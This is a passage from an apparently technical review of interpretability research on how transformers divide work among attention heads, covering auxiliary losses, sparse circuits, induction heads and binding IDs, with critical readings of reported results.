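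These pairs are fixed facts in the weights, unlike the pairs in a lookup task, but the study still gives a reason not to blame attention for every failure on new combinations. Behnia and colleagues reused two layers from a model trained on varied data, the one that converts tokens to vectors and the one that converts vectors back to tokens, and trained the other layers on data with little variety. Recall on new combinations improved only when they reused both. The attention heads were therefore not the main obstacle to recall, although poor training of the attention layers harmed how well the models learned positions and background patterns.

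### More heads, narrower heads

The number of heads limits how they can divide a task. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks that require several separate features of a sequence, such as adding its largest and smallest numbers. With one head per feature, a single-layer model needs only two dimensions per head. One head can track the largest number and the other the smallest, and a feed-forward network combines them.

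When a model has fewer heads than features, its attention layer can turn different sequences into almost the same vector, and the feed-forward network has to tell them apart. Yu and colleagues prove that the number of parameters must then grow at least as fast as (1/error)ᵏ, where k increases with the length of the sequence. For two features and one head with two dimensions, their formula gives k = 4.75 for 100 tokens and k = 11 for 200. Halving the permitted error multiplies this lower bound by about 27 for 100 tokens and by 2,048 for 200.

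A single head can still succeed if it is wide enough to carry the entire sequence, and the feed-forward network then does the retrieval. So a model can solve a task with several features without specialised heads. The theorem also concerns which solutions exist, and training may not find the one with a head for each feature.

Extra heads can be useful even when every query has only one right answer. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) studies how many relations of the form "this token should attend to that one" a layer can store. This capacity depends on the total key dimension, which is the number of heads multiplied by the width of each head's keys. The key and query matrices need enough weights to distinguish every possible set of relations, and their number of weights is proportional to the total key dimension times the model's width. The total key dimension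 needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of relations divided by the model's width, apart from logarithmic factors.

If there are more tokens than dimensions, the token vectors overlap, and the relations stored in one head interfere with one another. Spreading the relations over many narrow heads leaves fewer to interfere in each. This helps only if the heads compete, for example if the highest score wins or each head applies its own softmax. If the model added up the raw scores, many narrow heads would be equivalent to one wide head.

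Adler found in experiments that performance rose abruptly once the total key dimension passed a threshold. The advantage of several heads remained in a complete one-layer transformer that used fixed token vectors from the language model GPT-2 on a lookup task with one target per query. Heads that divide the relations in this way could show a double dissociation, even though all of them would be doing addressing. A double dissociation can therefore result from a shortage of storage, without any separation between addressing and content.

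## Can an auxiliary loss or a built-in constraint force roles apart?

Researchers can also try to force roles apart, either through the training objective or through the architecture. An auxiliary loss adds a term to the objective:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × extra term

The constant λ sets how much prediction accuracy can be traded for a lower extra term. A built-in constraint instead rules out some solutions, whatever the training data. Modularity is hard to write as an extra term because it depends on how changing one part affects the other jobs. Most auxiliary losses therefore penalize something easier to compute, such as the similarity between two heads, and training can often lower that quantity without separating any jobs.

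### Penalties on connections

The smallest networks in this line of work control an agent in a grid world and have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, gave each neuron a place on a plane and charged every connection a cost:

log((d − dₛ)|w| + 1)

Here w is the weight of the connection, d is the distance between its two neurons, and dₛ is a constant that adjusts how much distance counts relative to weight. The logarithm makes the penalty smaller for a few large weights than for many small ones. If d − dₛ is 1, the penalty is 2 log 2, or 1.39, for two weights of 1, but log 3, or 1.10, for a single weight of 2. A penalty on absolute values alone would be 2 in both cases. During training, neurons also swapped places whenever this lowered the total penalty.

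As the penalty grew, the networks split into modules that each handled movement along one axis. Soligo and colleagues checked what each module did by changing weights in the trained networks. In two of the three environments, the modules became fully independent. In the third, the agent had to reach one of two keys, and both modules still used the identity of the correct key because the task requires it. The penalty also moderately reduced how often the agent succeeded.

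Moving left and moving up are nearly independent jobs, so a network loses little by separating them. In a lookup, a penalty on connections can't separate binding from addressing without breaking the lookup, because addressing uses the marks that binding writes.

Filan and colleagues, whose clustering score appeared earlier, also trained simple image classifiers to have clustered weights, either by adding a loss term that rewards clustering or by starting from weights that were already clustered. Both methods made the networks more clusterable with little drop in accuracy.

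A network can become more clustered without computing anything different. Suppose a neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and blocks negative ones. It has one incoming connection of strength 1 from its own group and one outgoing connection of strength 1 to another group. Multiplying the first by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but the share of the neuron's connection strength that leaves the group falls from 50% to about 1%. Unless a clustering loss corrects for scale, training can lower the loss through this kind of rescaling.

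### Penalties on similar heads

In transformers, the obvious approach is to penalize similarity between heads. *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization* (2018), an early example, tried three penalties, alone and in combination. The first pushes apart the subspaces from which the heads take their input, the second pushes apart their outputs, and the third spreads out the positions they attend to. The first two use cosine similarity. The third multiplies the heads' attention weights at each position and adds up the products. If two heads both put weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the same two positions, the sum is 0.82, and it falls to 0.18 if one head reverses its weights.

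With the penalties, the base version of the original transformer performed about as well as the big version and trained nearly twice as fast. But better performance does not show that the heads took on different jobs.

Two heads can avoid the penalty on outputs while doing the same work. Suppose head 1 encodes the answer 7 as (3, 4, 0, 0) and head 2 encodes it as (0, 0, 3, 4). Their cosine similarity is 0, the best possible score if the penalty treats perpendicular outputs as fully different. But the output matrix can turn both vectors into the same signal, so removing either head alone leaves the answer intact. Heads can also avoid the penalty on positions, because an earlier layer may have copied the 7 to a second position, where the other head can read it.

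The position penalty can also discourage a useful division of roles, because heads with opposite effects can attend to the same positions. In Adhikari's two-head solution to the indirect-object task, both heads attend to some of the same names, but one mainly raises scores while the other lowers the wrong name's score.

A loss can instead target one attention pattern. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) uses a regulariser that promotes or suppresses attention between grammatically related words in BERT. This strengthens or weakens a single role but does not by itself separate it from others.

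### Training heads for their own task

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, trained language models on several classification tasks at once. For each task, they scored each head by how much turning it down changed that task's loss. They then removed the highest-scoring 30% of heads for each task and compared the drops in performance.

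In a version of BERT with 144 heads, many of the important heads were shared. These are the accuracies, in percent, on MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question).

| Heads removed | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.91 | 90.26 |
| Random 30% | 80.68 | 85.05 |
| Top 30% for MNLI | 58.23 | 61.39 |
| Top 30% for QNLI | 59.29 | 57.50 |

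Removing a task's own heads hurt performance on that task only slightly more than removing other heads did. The more similar two tasks were, the less their heads specialised.

To increase the separation, Li and colleagues changed the last part of training so that each task updated only its own most important heads. The rest of the network trained as before. They report better results on the original tasks and on new ones, without added parameters.

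Selecting heads by their effect on a task is closer to rewarding function than a similarity penalty is. But this method needs separate training examples for each job. Every example in a lookup requires binding, addressing and content together, so there are no addressing-only examples for updating the addressing heads.

### Vision heads that cover different regions

Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, created such examples for images. They began with DINOv2, which trains image models without labels. A student network sees one view of an image and is trained to match the output of a teacher network that sees another view.

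The first added loss, the inside-focus loss, chooses a random box in the image. The teacher receives only the contents of the box. The student receives the whole image, but its last attention layer keeps only the heads that attend most to the box and sets the others to zero. To match the teacher, the remaining heads must represent what is in the box. The outside-focus loss instead hides the box from the teacher, and the student keeps only the heads that attend most to the rest of the image.

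In a large model with 16 heads in its last layer, the heads came to favour different parts of the image. Each added loss had a weight of 0.05. These are the results, in percent:

| Measure | DINOv2 | With both losses |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with true object outlines, ImageNet-Segmentation | 63.67 | 67.29 |
| Overlap with true object outlines, PASCAL VOC | 58.10 | 60.68 |
| Classification by nearest neighbours | 81.7 | 80.3 |
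| Classification by a trained linear layer | 82.6 | 81.8 |

The gain on ImageNet-Segmentation ranged from 1.0 to 4.2 points across three model sizes. Neither loss on its own made much difference to segmentation. Accuracy fell in classification, where most images have one main object near the centre and attention to the edges is less useful.

Another experiment tested whether the heads can be used separately. The task was to retrieve images that share an object with a query image containing several objects. On the COCO dataset, the new losses lowered precision from 54.2% to 52.7% when the model used all its heads, but raised it from 55.2% to 55.9% when it used only the heads that attended to the chosen object. On PASCAL VOC, precision fell from 72.8% to 72.4% with all heads and rose from 74.2% to 75.8% with the selected heads. The gains are small, but they appeared only with selected heads,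 which is consistent with the heads having become more separate in function.

The trick with (3, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 4) doesn't work on this loss, which sets heads to zero during training so that they can't serve as backups for other heads. The separation is between regions of the image, though, which is closest to filtering. Every head still does its own addressing and carries its own content.

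### A prediction at every layer

Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, reports much larger effects from a loss that doesn't refer to heads at all. An ordinary language model predicts the next token only after its last layer. Kerce's six-layer model also makes a prediction after each earlier layer, and the training loss includes all six:

loss = CE(z₅, y) + 0.1 × Σ wₗ CE(zₗ, y), summed over layers l = 0 to 4

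CE is cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss. zₗ is the model's scores after layer l, and y is the correct next token. The weights wₗ = (l + 1)/6 rise from 1/6 to 5/6 and add up to 2.5. Multiplying them by 0.1 makes the five extra predictions together count a quarter as much as the final one.

Kerce argues that later layers in an ordinary model can correct errors left by earlier ones, so several layers end up doing similar work and can replace one another. Training each layer to predict the next token should push it to contribute something of its own. But the loss gives all six layers the same target, so it could just as easily lead several of them to learn the same thing.

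The control model had the same architecture, data and settings but no extra predictions. Both models had six heads per layer and were trained on instructional text for schoolchildren. The loss did change where the computation happened. With it, 26% of predictions had settled after the first two layers, compared with 5% in the control.

Kerce then removed pairs of heads from the last layer. Judging by their attention patterns, one pair tracked mentions of entities and the other attended to syntactic "anchors". The capitalisation test checks whether the model preserves a word's capital letters, the gender test whether it resolves gendered pronouns, and the Winograd test whether it resolves pronouns that require knowledge of the world. These are the changes in the probability of the right answer:

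| Test | Cases | Heads removed | With the per-layer loss | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | Entity | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Gender | 16 | Anchor | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Winograd | 50 | Entity | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

Kerce concludes that the loss makes ablation effects "5 to 23 times larger". The 23 comes from the 50 Winograd cases, where the supervised model's mean change was 1.15%, with a standard deviation of 6.32%. The standard error of the mean is therefore 6.32/√50, or 0.89%, so the mean is about 1.3 standard errors from zero. Kerce's own 95% interval runs from −0.38% to 3.12%. The control's interval, from −0.12% to 0.23%, also includes zero, so both numbers in the ratio may be zero. Removing the heads also made the right answer slightly more likely on average, whereas damage would make it less likely.

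The spread of the Winograd results is better evidence. The control's standard deviation was 0.63%, a tenth of the supervised model's. Removing these heads therefore changed individual predictions much more in the supervised model, even if the changes mostly cancelled out in the average.

The capitalisation result of −11.4% is an average over eight cases, so a single loss of 91 percentage points would be enough to produce it. A heat map in the paper also gives −2.7% and −0.7% for the same heads and test, which makes the ratio about 4.

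The heat map shows a more serious problem with the gender result. In the control, removing the entity heads changed the gender score by −3.3%, more than the −2.0% from removing the anchor heads in the supervised model. Kerce interprets this as entanglement in the control. However, the comparison uses the same head numbers in both models, and heads with the same number need not have the same function in two separately trained models. If the control resolves gender with the pair labelled "entity", the ratio of 6.7 compares the pair that resolves gender in the supervised model with the wrong pair in the control. Comparing the more important of the two pairs in each model would give the control the larger effect.

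Self-repair by later layers cannot explain the control's small effects either, because all the removed heads were in the last layer. Only the feed-forward part of that layer could respond to their removal. Other parts of the model may already have supplied the same information, or the heads may have contributed little to the test result.

The supervised model shows the pattern of a double dissociation. Removing the entity heads changed capitalisation by −2.7% and gender by −0.2% in the heat map, while removing the anchor heads affected gender but, by Kerce's account, had little effect on capitalisation. The effects are tiny, though. On Saha and colleagues' double dissociation index, where complete separation scores 1, the model could score at most 0.020 − 0.002 = 0.018.

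Greater damage could also mean that the model has become more fragile, like Zhang's pruned image models, without its jobs becoming more separate. Kerce acknowledges that redundancy may make the control more robust. Removing random pairs of heads from both models would help distinguish the explanations. A fragile model should do worse after losing almost any pair, while a modular one should do worse only on the relevant test.

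Kerce doesn't report the validation loss of either model, so we don't know how much the method reduces prediction accuracy. With only one model of each kind, some of the differences could also come from the random seed.

### Separate routes for matching and content

Built-in constraints can target the lookup's jobs more directly. Kehan Wang (2026), in *Role-Decoupled Attention Residuals*, changed which earlier layers an attention layer reads from. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads the running total of everything before it. Wang began with a design in which the model keeps the outputs of successive blocks of four layers as separate sources s₁, s₂ and so on, along with the original token vectors. Each layer then reads its own mixture of them:

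αᵢ = softmax(r · norm(sᵢ)), h = Σ αᵢ sᵢ

Here r is a learned vector for the layer, norm rescales a source to a standard size, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The layer computes its queries, keys and values from the same mixture h. Wang's version learns a second vector for each layer, so queries and keys come from one mixture and values from another.

In the lookup, this would let the values come mostly from the original token vectors, which contain the 7 but not the mark for b. The queries and keys could come from a later source that contains the mark. With a shared mixture, the value matrix has to remove the mark.

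The extra vectors add only 9,216 parameters to a model of 120 million and 19,968 to one of 343 million. Wang first compared several versions after training on 0.5 billion tokens, with one seed each. These are the validation losses, where lower is better:

| Version | 120M parameters | 343M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One shared mixture | 3.5416 | 3.4175 |
| Separate mixtures, both learned | 3.4994 | 3.3787 |
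| Two mixtures forced to be equal | 3.5413 | Not completed |
| Two mixtures averaged into one | 3.5410 | 3.4177 |
| Separate value mixture, fixed | 3.5393 | 3.4175 |

The loss fell by 0.0422 in the smaller model and 0.0388 in the larger one. The middle rows suggest that neither the extra parameters nor the extra computation explains the drop. In the last row, values had their own mixture, so matching and content were still on separate routes, but the mixture gave every source nearly the same weight throughout training. The loss hardly changed. So separation alone was not enough, and the model had to learn where its values should come from.

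The main experiment used five seeds at each size and four times as much data. Wang gave the two versions in each pair of runs the same starting weights and data order. Separate mixtures did better in all ten comparisons, by an average of 0.0301 in the smaller model and 0.0247 in the larger one. Most of the larger models with separate mixtures ran on different low-level code from their partners, which could affect the comparison, but separate mixtures also did better in the one larger pair that ran on matching code.

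The advantage was shrinking from the 0.0645 and 0.0664 measured after 0.25 billion tokens, so it might partly be a head start that a shared mixture would make up with longer training. Separate mixtures also slowed training by about 10% in the smaller model and 9% in the larger one, and used about 10% more memory. Since the runs were matched by number of tokens rather than by time, the slowdown reduces the practical gain.

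The two mixtures did not become the same during training. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixtures and 0.693 for mixtures with no source in common, averaged about 0.22 at both sizes. This shows that the trained models use the freedom to read content from different depths. It doesn't show that the keys are free of content or the values free of marks, because a single source can contain both. Wang did not remove or swap either mixture to see which job got worse.

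*The Dual-Stream Transformer* limits the values more strictly. It divides the residual stream into a token stream, which attention updates, and a contextual stream, which the feed-forward parts update. Values come only from the token stream, so a head can't directly copy anything a feed-forward part has written. But this would not separate the mark from the 7, because the first-layer head writes the mark through attention, which puts it in the token stream along with the digit.

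Kerce's two models have a similar division, but there the token stream xₜ stays frozen and every layer writes to the contextual stream xₑ. Kerce describes this as a way to eliminate hidden redundancy. By the equations in the paper, though, attention and the feed-forward part both read the sum x = xₜ + xₑ, so each layer changes the sum as follows:

new x = xₜ + (xₑ + attention(x) + feed-forward(x)) = x + attention(x) + feed-forward(x)

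An ordinary residual stream already includes the original token vector as one fixed term in a running total, so labelling that term separately doesn't restrict what the model can compute. A constraint on how the streams are stored has an effect only if some part of the model reads one stream without the other, as the attention values do in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*.

### Mostly zero weights

OpenAI researchers tried a more general constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained language models in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. Then, for each of several simple hand-made tasks, they pruned the model to find the smallest circuit that could still do it.

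Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar prediction loss. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely reduced performance on the task. Zhang's image models were pruned only after training, and their circuits had about as many nodes as before. But pruning can still leave fewer connections between those nodes, so this difference is only weak evidence that a model has to be sparse while it learns.

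*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the finding to single weights. It compares sparse models with dense ones, including Pythia-70M, and reports that many of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in the dense models.

The conference version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes the constraint as trading capability for interpretability. In a post announcing the paper, the OpenAI team wrote that the models are extremely expensive to train and run, and that the method will probably never be used to train frontier models directly. The team has also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, using linear maps called bridges to translate between the sparse and dense models' internal vectors.

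A small circuit may also misrepresent how the model works. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026) replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match the models' computations.

An invented example shows how a circuit can pass both of OpenAI's tests and still be misleading. Suppose one mechanism adds 2 to the score of the right answer. Two other parts, P and N, cancel each other: P adds 3 and N subtracts 3. The whole model scores 2, which is enough to answer correctly. Pruning might keep only P, which scores 3, so it can do the task alone. Removing P from the whole model leaves 2 − 3 = −1, which gives a wrong answer. P therefore appears both sufficient and necessary, but N cancels it in the whole model, and the mechanism that produces the answer isn't in the circuit.

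Cross-layer transcoders, a related method, have a documented failure of this kind. They are simpler networks trained to imitate a model's internal steps so that researchers can trace its circuits. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoders could replace a circuit of several successive steps with a sum of one-step circuits that behaved the same way. In a lookup, an error like this would merge binding and matching into one step and hide the division researchers were looking for.

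A small circuit can be faithful without being modular. Its number of connections measures how much of the model a task needs, but a head in a very small circuit could still have keys that encode content. Sparse weights make this easier to check, because fewer connections lead into each key and value.

### The same constraint on synthetic data and text

None of these studies applies the same loss to both a lookup task and a language model. The closest comparison is an older constraint that Lamb, He and colleagues (2021) tested on synthetic images and on text in *Transformers with Competitive Ensembles of Independent Mechanisms*. They divided each position's vector into parts called mechanisms, each with its own weights. The mechanisms exchange information only through a small attention layer, and they compete through a softmax at every position that determines how much each one can update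 its part after attention.

In the synthetic task, Lamb and colleagues placed a handwritten digit on the left of each image and an unrelated photograph on the right. The model generated the images pixel by pixel with two mechanisms. Early in training, the mechanisms responded mainly to light and dark pixels. Later, one was active almost only on the digit side and the other almost only on the photograph side.

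They then used the same design in BERT, with two mechanisms in nine of its twelve layers. These are the validation losses:

| Model | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 110M | 2.096 |
| Ordinary BERT, larger | 130M | 2.040 |
| Separate mechanisms, no competition | 130M | 2.033 |
| Separate mechanisms with competition | 130M | 2.027 |
| Separate mechanisms in all twelve layers | 110M | 2.112 |

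At 130 million parameters, separation lowered the loss by 0.007, and competition lowered it by another 0.006. Dividing all twelve layers raised the loss above that of an ordinary model of the same size, so the researchers left the first two layers and the last one undivided. After further training, the model with competition did better than the larger ordinary BERT on three of five language tasks and slightly worse on the other two.

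The division of work was also less clear than in the images. One mechanism in BERT was especially active on full stops, mainly those that ended a sentence rather than those in numbers or web addresses. The text was not built from two independent sources, so there was no known division to compare this with. Lamb and colleagues' activity scores show where each mechanism was allowed to update its part. They did not remove a mechanism from either model, so the full-stop mechanism might still be unnecessary for predicting what comes after a sentence ends.

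## Do large language models look things up in the same way?

Language models trained on ordinary text, without any added loss or constraint, develop heads that behave like the induction heads of toy models. It is less clear how much large models depend on them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers during training and looked closely at a few heads in a 13-billion-parameter model, but its strongest experiments covered only the small models.

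### Finding the place and copying what is there

In a two-layer model without feed-forward parts, researchers can work out from the weights which heads do induction. That is much harder in a large model, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by what it does when a string of random tokens is repeated. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, which they call prefix matching, and raise that token's score, which they call copying. Prefix matching corresponds roughly to addressing, and copying to content.

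A head can score well on prefix matching but badly on copying. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a head that repeated text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. Another head, which helped the model translate between English, French and German, scored 0.85 and 0.20. This second head found the right place at least as reliably, but its output raised the score of the token there much less. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process this output further.

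A third head matched patterns instead of words. The researchers wrote lines that each followed one of four templates and ended with the template's number. After "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word but follows another template. Across similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to correct positions. The lookup has the same form as "a 3 b 7 c 2 b ?", but the cue matches by category. The researchers picked these three heads as examples and did not remove them, so we don't know how much the model relied on them.

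### Where the causal evidence stops

To measure how much a model gains from earlier text, Olsson and colleagues subtracted its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same window in models of every size with more than one layer. One-layer models showed neither change. The timing matches closely, but some other change in that window could have caused both.

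One experiment changed the architecture so that induction became easier. In place of its own key, each position j used a blend with the key before it:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns α for each head, and σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. In "b 7", the key at the 7 can then contain the b, so the architecture does the binding and a single layer can do the lookup. One-layer models with this change learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner than they had without it. The change made more difference to small models, so it is weaker evidence about large ones.

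The researchers also removed heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all. In small attention-only models, almost all of the gain from earlier text came from induction heads. They did not do this for their full-scale models. By their estimate, the cost of removing every head in turn grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model 100 times larger costs about 460 times as much to test. This is how they rated their own evidence:

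| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward parts | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

### Removing the heads from larger models

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran ablations on 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the prompt demonstrates.

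To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, each containing ten worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with the average. If the probability of the right answer rose, the head was carrying information about the task.

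The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score shared no heads in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. The top 2% is only one head in the smallest model, which has 48 heads, and about 20 in a model with 1,024 heads, where a 5% overlap is one head. The two scores were still correlated, with function-vector heads typically ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

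Because of this correlation, removing the top induction heads can also remove some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy on the example-based tasks fell about as much as when they removed random heads, at least in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect.

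The measure used in 2022, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, gave a different result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced that difference in loss more than removing function-vector heads did, although the contrast shrank as models grew. So the term "in-context learning" had covered two abilities that depend on different heads.

The ablations are weaker evidence about lookup, because most of these tasks require the model to apply a rule to a new input, which a head that only copies earlier tokens can't do. The results count against the broad claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, but they don't show whether large models use these heads to retrieve a name or number from the text. Yin and Steinhardt's induction score is also based on literal repetition, so a head that matches mainly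 by category, like the one that linked "January bird" to "April fish", could score low and be left in place.

Some induction heads may develop into function-vector heads during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. The researchers found no heads that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, and that training models without induction heads would test this.

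### Five induction heads and their neighbours

Wang, whose map of connections between heads appeared earlier, measured literal copying directly. Each prompt was 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and Wang calculated the gain from copying as the drop in loss from the first block to the second.

Removing the five induction heads of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, eliminated 60.8% of this gain. Removing their whole community of 30 heads eliminated 94.7%, as reported earlier. Removing random sets of 30 heads, with the same number in each layer as the community, eliminated only 1.9%, so the damage wasn't a general effect of losing 30 heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) also matches its random heads to the induction heads layer by layer.

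About two-fifths of the copying therefore remained without the heads that a standard behavioural test identifies. Removing the other 25 heads one at a time had almost no effect, and Wang interprets them as redundant. This resembles Tang and colleagues' toy model, where several heads could do each step. It is unclear which step the extra heads in GPT-2 perform. Some might match cues, while others might only help prepare the marks. Removing the 25 heads and keeping the five would help distinguish these roles.

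The connections between the heads match the toy mechanism. Using only the weights, Wang found that the same head in layer 4 had the strongest connection to the keys of each of the five induction heads, out of all the heads that could write to them. This layer 4 head attends to the previous token.

By one measure, earlier heads in two language models are better placed to influence where later heads read than what they copy. Wang compared each connection between two heads with what a random orientation would give. In GPT-2 small, connections to later heads' keys were above chance for 55% of pairs and below it for 34%, while connections to values were above chance for 25% and below it for 65%. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 6.9 billion parameters, connections to keys were above chance for 84% of pairs and below it for 4%, and connections to values were above chance for 31% and below it for 50%. Elhage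 and colleagues had already noticed that connections through values were rare in small attention-only models. However, a weak connection can still carry something important.

Wang's other experiment is less informative about lookup. Deleting two chosen directions from the residual stream eliminated 82–96% of the copying gain in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, whereas deleting two random directions eliminated at most 3%. But deleting the chosen directions also damaged ordinary prediction. In Pythia-6.9B, the loss on ordinary text rose by 8.6 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8 nats, so Pythia can have kept little of its ability to predict text. The deletion was more selective in GPT-2 small, where it eliminated 92.3% of the copying gain and raised the loss by 1.6 nats, but that rise still multiplies perplexity by about five.

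### Does toy recall predict performance on text?

Another kind of transfer concerns architectures. If a design does badly at synthetic recall, it may also do badly on text. In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues tested this with gated convolutions, which combine tokens using filters that don't depend on the input and then multiply the result by a transformed copy of the input. They trained these models and attention models on the Pile, with 70 to 360 million parameters, and separated the recall tokens from the rest. These are the perplexities for the middle size, where lower is better:

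| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens | Share of the gap due to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 125M | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 | – |
| Hyena, 158M | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 | 100% |
| RWKV, 169M | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 | 100% |
| H3, 168M | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 | 88.4% |
| Convolution without gating, 128M | 16.98 | 25.62 | 16.46 | 40.1% |

Hyena and RWKV were slightly better than attention on tokens that did not require recall, so recall accounts for their entire disadvantage. On average, recall accounted for 82% of the gap between gated convolutions and attention, although recall tokens are only a small part of the text. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on recall tokens than an attention model with 70 million, with a perplexity of 3.43 compared with 2.41.

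Arora and colleagues then tried to fix the weakness by giving a convolutional model an extra operation, such as attention, that acts only where a pair of tokens repeats. Adding it to fewer than 10% of the layers was enough to beat the transformer baseline on the Pile. This is stronger support than the accounting in the table, because the researchers changed the model's ability to recall and its overall performance changed too.

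In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a general method called MAD. It scores an architecture by its average accuracy on six synthetic tasks: plain, fuzzy and noisy recall, selective copying, compression and memorisation. They tested 21 small two-block architectures, then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

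Among successively improved versions of Hyena, those with higher synthetic scores had lower perplexity on the Pile at every compute budget. The same relation held between Mamba and a version that also contained attention layers, though comparing only two designs gives weak evidence. The correlation was noisier across architecture families. Memorisation scores did not predict perplexity, perhaps because they were about the same for all the designs.

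The prediction also depends on how the text is divided into tokens. When Poli and colleagues trained models on individual bytes, the transformer did worse than the alternatives, including designs without attention, at every compute budget they tried. A single synthetic score can't predict both this ranking and the one for models trained on larger tokens.

Later work partly supports the focus on recall. *HydraHead* (2026) starts with Qwen3-1.7B, a pretrained model, and identifies the heads that matter most for retrieving a fact from a long text. It keeps ordinary attention in those heads and converts the others to linear attention, which requires less computation but has a memory of fixed size. With seven linear heads for every ordinary one, the model performed about as well on long texts as a model trained in the same way with three linear layers for every ordinary layer. It therefore needed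 ordinary attention in about an eighth of its heads instead of a quarter of its layers, as we would expect if linear attention mainly lacks exact recall. The model also improved on the original Qwen model by more than 69% at retrieval from texts of 512,000 tokens, but that gain partly reflects further training on long texts.

However, a design that depends on one branch for synthetic recall may not need that branch for every retrieval task on text, as Qian and colleagues' hybrid showed.

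In *Zoology* and MAD, the difficulty of a task for an architecture transfers to language models, but it doesn't depend on how the trained model divides the work. Based and a two-layer transformer, for example, both do well at recall, although one binds with a convolution and the other with an attention head. To find out whether language models keep addressing and content separate, researchers have to change the models' internal vectors.

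### Binding by number instead of by name

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) examines lookup in LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters. In the main task, the text might say that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer that Bob lives in Bangkok, the model has to look up Bob's country in the text and combine it with a fact it learned in training, that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand.

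The researchers ran the model on one text, replaced the vectors at a single name or country with those from another text, and froze the first text's other vectors. Suppose the second text begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. When its vectors for "Italy" replace those for "France", the model answers the question about Alice with "Rome".

This result means that the mark on "Italy" in LLaMA must be something that Alice and Carol have in common, such as belonging to the first pair in the text. If LLaMA worked like the two-layer lookup model, "Italy" would carry a mark for its own cue, Carol, and a query for Alice wouldn't match it.

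Feng and Steinhardt call this mark a binding ID. The name and the country in a pair get the same ID, and it doesn't depend on which name or country they are. They proposed that the model simply adds the ID to the rest of the information:

vector at the country = f(country) + b(k)

Here f(country) represents the country and b(k) the k-th ID. Names have a similar formula with their own vectors. If this is right, subtracting the average vector for first countries from the average for second countries should cancel the f(country) terms and leave only the difference between the IDs. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap their IDs without changing the countries.

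The table gives the share of answers that still followed the original text:

| Question about | No change | Countries' IDs swapped | Names' IDs swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second name | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

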